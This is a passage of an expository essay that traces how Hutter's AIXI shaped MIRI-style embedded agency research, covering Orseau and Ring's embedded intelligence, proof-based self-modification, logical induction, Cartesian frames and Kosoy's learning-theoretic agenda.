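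Michael Cohen, a computer scientist, made a more careful version of the objection in an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He argues that models of worlds must have inputs and outputs even though worlds themselves have none. A model has to produce observations, and it either takes the agent's actions as input or predicts them along with everything else. He thinks Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant want models that, like worlds, have no inputs or outputs. He considers the difference between worlds and models "unavoidable, and unproblematic".

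"Unavoidable" seems right, since an agent can't use a model that gives no information about what it will observe. "Unproblematic" goes too far. A model that takes actions as input, as AIXI's hypotheses do, leaves out the computation that chooses them. Joint AIXI uses a model that predicts actions, but Wyeth and Hutter later found that its guarantees are much weaker. Such an agent may also have to work out what follows from an action that its model predicts it will never take, which is the difficulty in the five-and-ten problem.

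### A hole for the agent

Demski and Garrabrant defined embedded agency by reversing AIXI's features, and they worry that they may have kept AIXI's way of dividing up the world. When the agent in the five-and-ten problem does badly, they can try a different agent in its place, but only after splitting the universe into an agent and "the rest of the universe with a hole for the agent", which they say is most of the work. They ask whether there is a correct answer to what would have happened, or whether they are fooling themselves by the way they set up the problem.

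"Embedded Agency" grants that this objection may be right, but replies that something is still unexplained. People take the $10 without difficulty, so intelligent agents must do something when they decide, and nobody can yet write down what it is. This is a good defence of the five-and-ten problem, because a decision procedure that knows all the facts and takes the smaller sum has gone wrong however one divides the world.

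The same division appears elsewhere in the article. Demski and Garrabrant say that treating the design of a successor as a separate problem is itself dualistic, since to an embedded agent its future self is just another part of the environment. They are also unsure about Bensinger's bridge hypotheses, which connect a description of the universe to the agent's sensations, because each one still describes the universe as if from outside. In 2012, Orseau and Ring had judged embedded agents in a similar way, by imagining a superintelligent designer who chooses which agent to place in the world.

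Game theory is another source of these habits, and Demski and Garrabrant call its special treatment of players "almost as bad" as dualism. They also say their four problems are largely rearranged from those in Soares and Fallenstein's technical agenda. So AIXI probably influenced how they arranged and explained the problems more than which problems they chose.

The article could still mislead by treating world-models and decision theory as separate topics. This split matches Hutter's equation, which has one part that models the world and another that picks the best action. The article's warning about overlap helps, but nobody knows whether a good theory of Emmy would have these two parts. Demski and Garrabrant doubt even the division into self-knowledge, physical hypotheses and a bridge between them, and say it is certainly not how they imagine babies learning.

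## Where did the critics put AIXI aside?

Not all of MIRI's theory started from AIXI, although *Embedded Agency* explains a whole research field by its differences from AIXI. In 2014, in the discussion of *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the post that presented the Precommitment game, a reader asked Soares how far he was trying to solve naturalized induction. "Zero," he answered. He said that he didn't spend much time thinking about AIXI. He thought it obviously wasn't ideal, and he couldn't use it to study self-modification, so he was inclined to shrug and move on. When the choice was his, he used or built toy models that were closer to the problems he cared about.

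He had written about AIXI because those reasons were not obvious to other people, and because ignoring it was not "the most cunning strategy" for getting to know researchers who worked with it. He hoped to show them specific problems they might want to work on together.

The comment doesn't cover Soares's later work, and within a year his report on realistic world-models had taken its form from Hutter's problem. But the comment is good evidence about the work on self-modification, and the post gives a reason for putting AIXI aside in that work. An AI that improves itself has to acquire new hardware, redesign itself and keep its goals throughout. AIXI's equation can't represent this, because it assumes that the agent will always be AIXI. Soares preferred other models, including Botworld, results about programs that read each other's code before playing a game, and a theory by Laurent Orseau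 and Mark Ring.

### A program placed in a world

That last theory is itself a descendant of AIXI. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, started from the Legg-Hutter measure and removed the separation between agent and environment in stages:

1. They gave the agent a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of computing steps per cycle. This followed the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had defined the best agent as the best program for a given machine.
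2. They let the agent choose its own next program along with each action.
3. They moved the agent's program and memory into the environment, which can read and rewrite both. The agent now only proposes its next program, and the environment determines which one it gets. A separate machine of unlimited power still runs the program.
4. They removed the separate machine, so that the environment carries out the agent's computation too.

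After the third stage, the agent no longer needs channels for actions and percepts, because the environment can write anything directly into its memory. After the fourth, it no longer needs a time limit, because the environment determines how much computing it gets. The best agent is then

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{l}} V(\pi_1)$$

$$V(\pi_{1:t-1}) := \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{1:t-1})\left[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\right]$$

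Here $\pi_1$ is the initial program, at most *l* bits long, and $\pi_t$ is whatever occupies the agent's part of the world at step *t*. The function ρ gives the probability that the world will turn the earlier contents into $\pi_t$. The function *u* gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_t$ is a discount.

In one of their examples, the world is a cellular automaton and the program is a square of cells. Part of the square is a pattern they call the agent's "heart", and *u* is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. Suppose one initial square stays still, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.9. Another can dodge gliders, and its heart survives each step with probability 0.99. The first heart survives 0.9/0.1 = 9 further steps on average and the second survives 99, so the second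 square is the better program, even if it contains no description of the heart or the goal.

An anvil needs no special treatment here, since it is another way for the world to overwrite the program. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI can neither predict nor control changes to the device that runs it. They also show that when an environment contains the agent's code, no agent can match every other agent's long-run performance in all environments, because for any agent, some environment always gives it 0 and every other agent 1. Omega is a milder case, since it trades only with robots whose registers have a certain form.

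### Who does the choosing?

Hutter's equation has a maximum for every cycle, because AIXI chooses again each time. Orseau and Ring's equation has only one maximum, over initial programs, and everything afterwards follows from ρ. They write that only the process that writes the first program, such as its programmers, makes a genuine choice. In a footnote, they suggest thinking of ρ as a universal prior like Solomonoff's, adjusted for what humans already know.

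The equation therefore ranks programs from the standpoint of a designer who already has beliefs about the world and can fill *l* bits of it with a program. Soares had no definition of what it means for a world to contain an agent. Orseau and Ring avoid the question by putting the agent there themselves. Demski and Garrabrant worried about this arrangement, in which the universe has a hole for the agent. The equation gives no account of how the program itself should form beliefs, except that it should do whatever the best program does.

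The designer's view is still a fair description of what programmers face, since they write an initial program and can't fully control what happens to it later. Orseau and Ring also recognise that the programmers are part of the environment, and that the boundary between agent and environment may disappear soon after the first step. But their equation assumes an answer to the problem of naturalized induction, because it can't rank anything without ρ.

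In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares used a variant of this theory to study agents that rewrite themselves. Their version relied on formal logic, and an agent needed a proof that a rewrite was safe. The agent's future versions were ordinary parts of its environment, which led to two problems.

Suppose the agent wants to hand control to a successor that uses the same rules of proof. To approve the successor, it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which also causes the five-and-ten problem, implies that a consistent system can't prove this about itself. The agent therefore rejects even an obviously harmless rewrite of itself.

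If the designers simply let the agent trust its successors' proofs, it may put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button once, on any day it likes. It reasons that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will, so the button will get pressed even if today's version waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button never gets pressed.

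### Prices for mathematical statements

Soares had shown, in his argument about bounded predictors, that an embedded agent must reason about programs it can't run. The most successful work on this problem was *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

They use a digit of π to show why ordinary probability theory can't handle logical uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact a 7, then every statement logically implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian therefore has to be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

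Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. Traders buy and sell shares at the market's prices. A slow process, such as a community of mathematicians, keeps proving statements, and $D_n$ is the set it has proved by day *n*. A trader's running time on day *n* can't grow faster than some fixed power of *n*.

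Let $T_i$ be what a trader buys and sells on day *i*, including the cash it pays or receives. Let *W* be any way of labelling statements true or false that simple logic and the proofs so far haven't ruled out. The trader exploits the market if the possible values of its holdings,

$$\left\{\, W\!\left(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\right) \;:\; n \ge 1,\; W \text{ consistent with } D_n \right\}$$

have a lower limit but no upper limit. Such a trader can gain any amount while risking only a limited sum. A logical inductor is a market that no trader of this kind can exploit.

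Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $4.50 before then. From that day on, every share is worth $1. The trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and its gains have no limit, so a logical inductor can't leave the price at 50 cents.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. If someone then proves that at least one of the statements is true, the shares are together worth at least $10.

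Because of this pressure, prices can become accurate before a proof is found. For example, a program might take ever longer to run on larger inputs but always print 0, 1 or 2, even though no single proof covers every input. A trader that bet on this pattern could profit from any market that underpriced it. For each new input, a logical inductor therefore comes to assign a probability close to 1 that the program will print one of these numbers, long before anyone could finish running it.

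### How close is this to Solomonoff?

The algorithm in *Logical Induction* goes through a list of all such traders, combines them into one large trader that takes more of them into account each day, and sets prices at which the large trader can't profit. Solomonoff induction similarly combines all programs into a mixture, so that none of them can predict much better than the mixture. Garrabrant and colleagues call their method a "Solomonoff-style approach". MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, describes it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's theory. That theory had an ideal but uncomputable method for handling uncertainty about observations, but no method for uncertainty about mathematics.

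When a logical inductor predicts a sequence of bits, its final probabilities dominate Solomonoff's mixture, meaning they are never less than some fixed fraction of the mixture's. The mixture does not dominate the logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why by considering all the ways to label every statement of arithmetic true or false that are consistent with the usual axioms. A logical inductor gives these labelings, taken together, a positive probability, but Solomonoff's mixture gives them zero.

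The result concerns the values that the prices approach over infinitely many days. A computer can't calculate those values, although it can calculate the prices on any particular day. The result is therefore consistent with Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can match Solomonoff's mixture.

A more important difference for embedded agents is that the experts in logical induction, called traders, don't have to contain a complete world. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is both an expert that makes predictions and a complete world, so AIXI has to be bigger than the world. A logical inductor can have sensible beliefs about things far too big for it to calculate. It is still bigger than each of its traders, because it has to work out what they would all do.

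Solomonoff's theory was more of a test for this method than its origin. Garrabrant had been looking for a single method that could learn both logical relationships, such as that a program can't print both 3 and 4, and statistical ones, such as that about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s. Simple methods for learning one kind had turned out to be incompatible with simple methods for learning the other. *Logical Induction* lists 17 properties that people had wanted from such a method, and doing at least as well as Solomonoff's mixture is only one of them. The algorithm was meant to have just two of these properties. A computer had to be able to run it, and no efficient trader could be able to exploit it. Ten others followed, including the one about Solomonoff. The idea of testing beliefs by betting against them comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who used it to defend ordinary probability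 theory.

Hutter had worked on the same problem. In 2013 he and several colleagues proposed a way to assign probabilities to logical statements so that a general rule becomes certain once every instance has been checked. Will Sawin and Demski showed the same year that no computer could approximate those probabilities. A method that is consistent in the limit can't have both this kind of certainty and computability, so Garrabrant and colleagues kept computability and gave up the certainty.

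Logical inductors also deal with a paradox similar to the one reflective oracles were invented to solve. An example is a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch suddenly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would work. The definition therefore requires their orders to change continuously with the price, so there is always some price at which a trader does nothing. The inductor's prices for a series of such statements get extremely close to 50 cents, and no efficient trader can tell whether a given price is above or below it.

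But a logical inductor isn't an agent. It has no method for choosing actions or which statement to think about next, and its prices may take an extremely long time to become reasonable. Hutter turned Solomonoff induction into AIXI by adding actions and rewards. Adding them to logical induction doesn't solve the five-and-ten problem, because the agent would still need to know what follows from an action it won't take.

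### Many Cartesian boundaries

In 2020 Garrabrant returned to the Cartesian boundary itself. He didn't try to remove it, but allowed many boundaries in the same world. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame as one way of dividing the world into an agent and an environment:

$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

*A* is the set of things the agent can do, *E* is the set of states the environment can be in, and each pair leads to one of the possible worlds in *W*. A frame is therefore a table with the agent's options as rows and the environment's states as columns. In their example, a driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

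| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Swapping the table's rows and columns gives a frame in which the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment. A driver who has already committed to the highway is an agent with one row, and in the theory she is a "subagent" of the driver who could still choose. The driver and the weather together make an agent with six rows and one column. Four of those rows contain a 5, and identical rows count as the same option in the theory, so this agent has three distinct options.

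Frames don't need a special channel for observations either. Roughly, an agent can observe whether it is raining if, for any two of its options, it also has the option of taking the first when it rains and the second when it doesn't. The driver in the table can't do this, but she could if the table had two more rows: 5, 5, 7 for taking the highway only in rain, and 1, 5, 5 for taking the seaside road only in rain.

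In *Embedded Agency*, Alexei, the player of the video game, can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. Frames, by contrast, are designed for agents with parts. For example, a company can be one agent, with its sales and finance departments as agents within it. A personal assistant may be a subagent of the company and of sales, but not of finance.

The theory also clarifies the argument about how to wire AIXItl to a robot. Soares and the reader who ran AIXItl as a virtual program used different frames for the same game. Soares's frame had a row for each command that AIXItl could put in the output register, and none of those rows led to the $100. The reader's frame had a row for each complete program that the robot could run, and some of those rows did.

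*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) describes a frame as a dualistic way to carve up a world in which the agent is still embedded. The agent is embedded in the sense that the possible worlds can include everything about it. But each frame still assumes that the agent can freely choose any row and that every choice has a definite result in every column. Emmy, the embedded agent, doesn't have this function from choices to results. The theory lets her compare boundaries, but it doesn't tell her how to find her own options by examining the world she is in.

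Cartesian frames, like AIXI, separate an agent from an environment, but they have a different source. Garrabrant and his co-authors present them as a generalisation of the tables that decision theorists use. They also connect them with Leonard Savage's question of whether the best choice in a simplified description of a problem is still best in a more detailed one. The definition of a Cartesian frame contains no programs, prior weights or learning.

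### Kosoy starts from AIXI

Vanessa Kosoy, who has done research for MIRI, took almost the opposite approach to Soares. When she updated her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, in 2023, she named AIXI as its starting point. An intelligent agent, in her account, learns from observations, prefers simple explanations and makes plans to achieve goals. Bayesian updating, Solomonoff's weights and the maximisation of expected utility are mathematical versions of these, and together they make AIXI. She then listed what was wrong with the result and set out to replace it piece by piece:

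| In AIXI | Kosoy's objection | Her replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses are arbitrary programs | Planning with them takes too much computing power | A more limited language in which good plans are feasible to find |
| Each hypothesis gives definite probabilities | The true environment may not be on the list | Hypotheses that leave some things open |
| Rewards are part of the percepts | People care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria | Goals that concern the world itself |
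| Simplicity applies to programs that print percepts | Physics is simple in terms of particles or fields, not the colours on a retina | Hypotheses about physics and computation |
| The Legg-Hutter measure scores agents on given rewards | Real systems don't come with a known goal | A way to infer a system's goal from its behaviour |

Replacing the programs is harder than limiting their running time. Ten objects with ten possible states each have $10^{10}$ combined states, so an agent can't plan by going through them all. Kosoy wants a language that describes the structure of such a world, for instance as separate parts or as processes on different timescales, so the agent can use it to plan.

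Kosoy also wants guarantees for each environment, whereas AIXI is optimal only on average. Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error grows in proportion to the length of the true program, but Kosoy shows by example that agents can't have a similar guarantee. In her example, an agent earns a reward only after it enters a 20-bit password. The password takes only about 20 bits to describe, but the agent may have to try hundreds of thousands of the roughly one million possibilities. Any agent would face this problem, so she takes it as a sign that theorists need a different kind of guarantee.

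Kosoy's replacement for definite probabilities is the most developed. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she says that she and her collaborators invented infra-Bayesianism for cases where the true environment isn't among the agent's hypotheses. They borrowed the idea of imprecise probability from economists and decision theorists. For Lattimore and colleagues' sequence, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can state that each even bit copies the one before it and leave the odd bits open, so that it represents every probability distribution that obeys the rule.

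The agent judges an action by its lowest expected reward under any of these distributions. Suppose one bet has an expected reward of 0.6 under all of them, while another's ranges from 0.2 to 1. The agent takes the first because its worst case is better. Kosoy describes this as a game against an opponent called Murphy, who picks the distribution. Shannon's chess program used minima, which Hutter replaced with averages. This method brings minima back, but only for what the hypothesis leaves unspecified.

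Kosoy doesn't want to replace expected utility. She thinks the many useful theories built on it count in its favour, and that anyone who objects to it should offer something better. She is also still interested in Solomonoff's weights, and suggests that Lattimore and colleagues' positive result about normalised predictors could offer another way to handle environments that aren't on the list.

Kosoy's agenda includes agents that think about and improve their own reasoning. Soares left AIXI aside because it cannot do this, but Kosoy treats the ability as one more thing to add. She wrote in 2023 that most of the work was still to be done.

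### Which work descends from AIXI?

Kosoy's agenda and Orseau and Ring's theory come directly from AIXI, as do reflective AIXI and the form of the score that Soares wanted for embedded agents. Logical induction draws partly on Solomonoff induction but not on the part of AIXI that chooses actions. Botworld and Cartesian frames come from neither AIXI nor Solomonoff induction, although Soares used Botworld to test AIXItl. Fallenstein and Soares's variant took its setting from Orseau and Ring and its two problems from logic.

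AIXI therefore served as a template for only part of the programme. It was most useful to people who asked how an agent should learn about a world or how to score what it does there, because Hutter's equation gives definite answers that they could modify. The equation has no term for an agent rewriting itself, trusting a successor or consisting of smaller agents, so people who studied those problems had to use other approaches.
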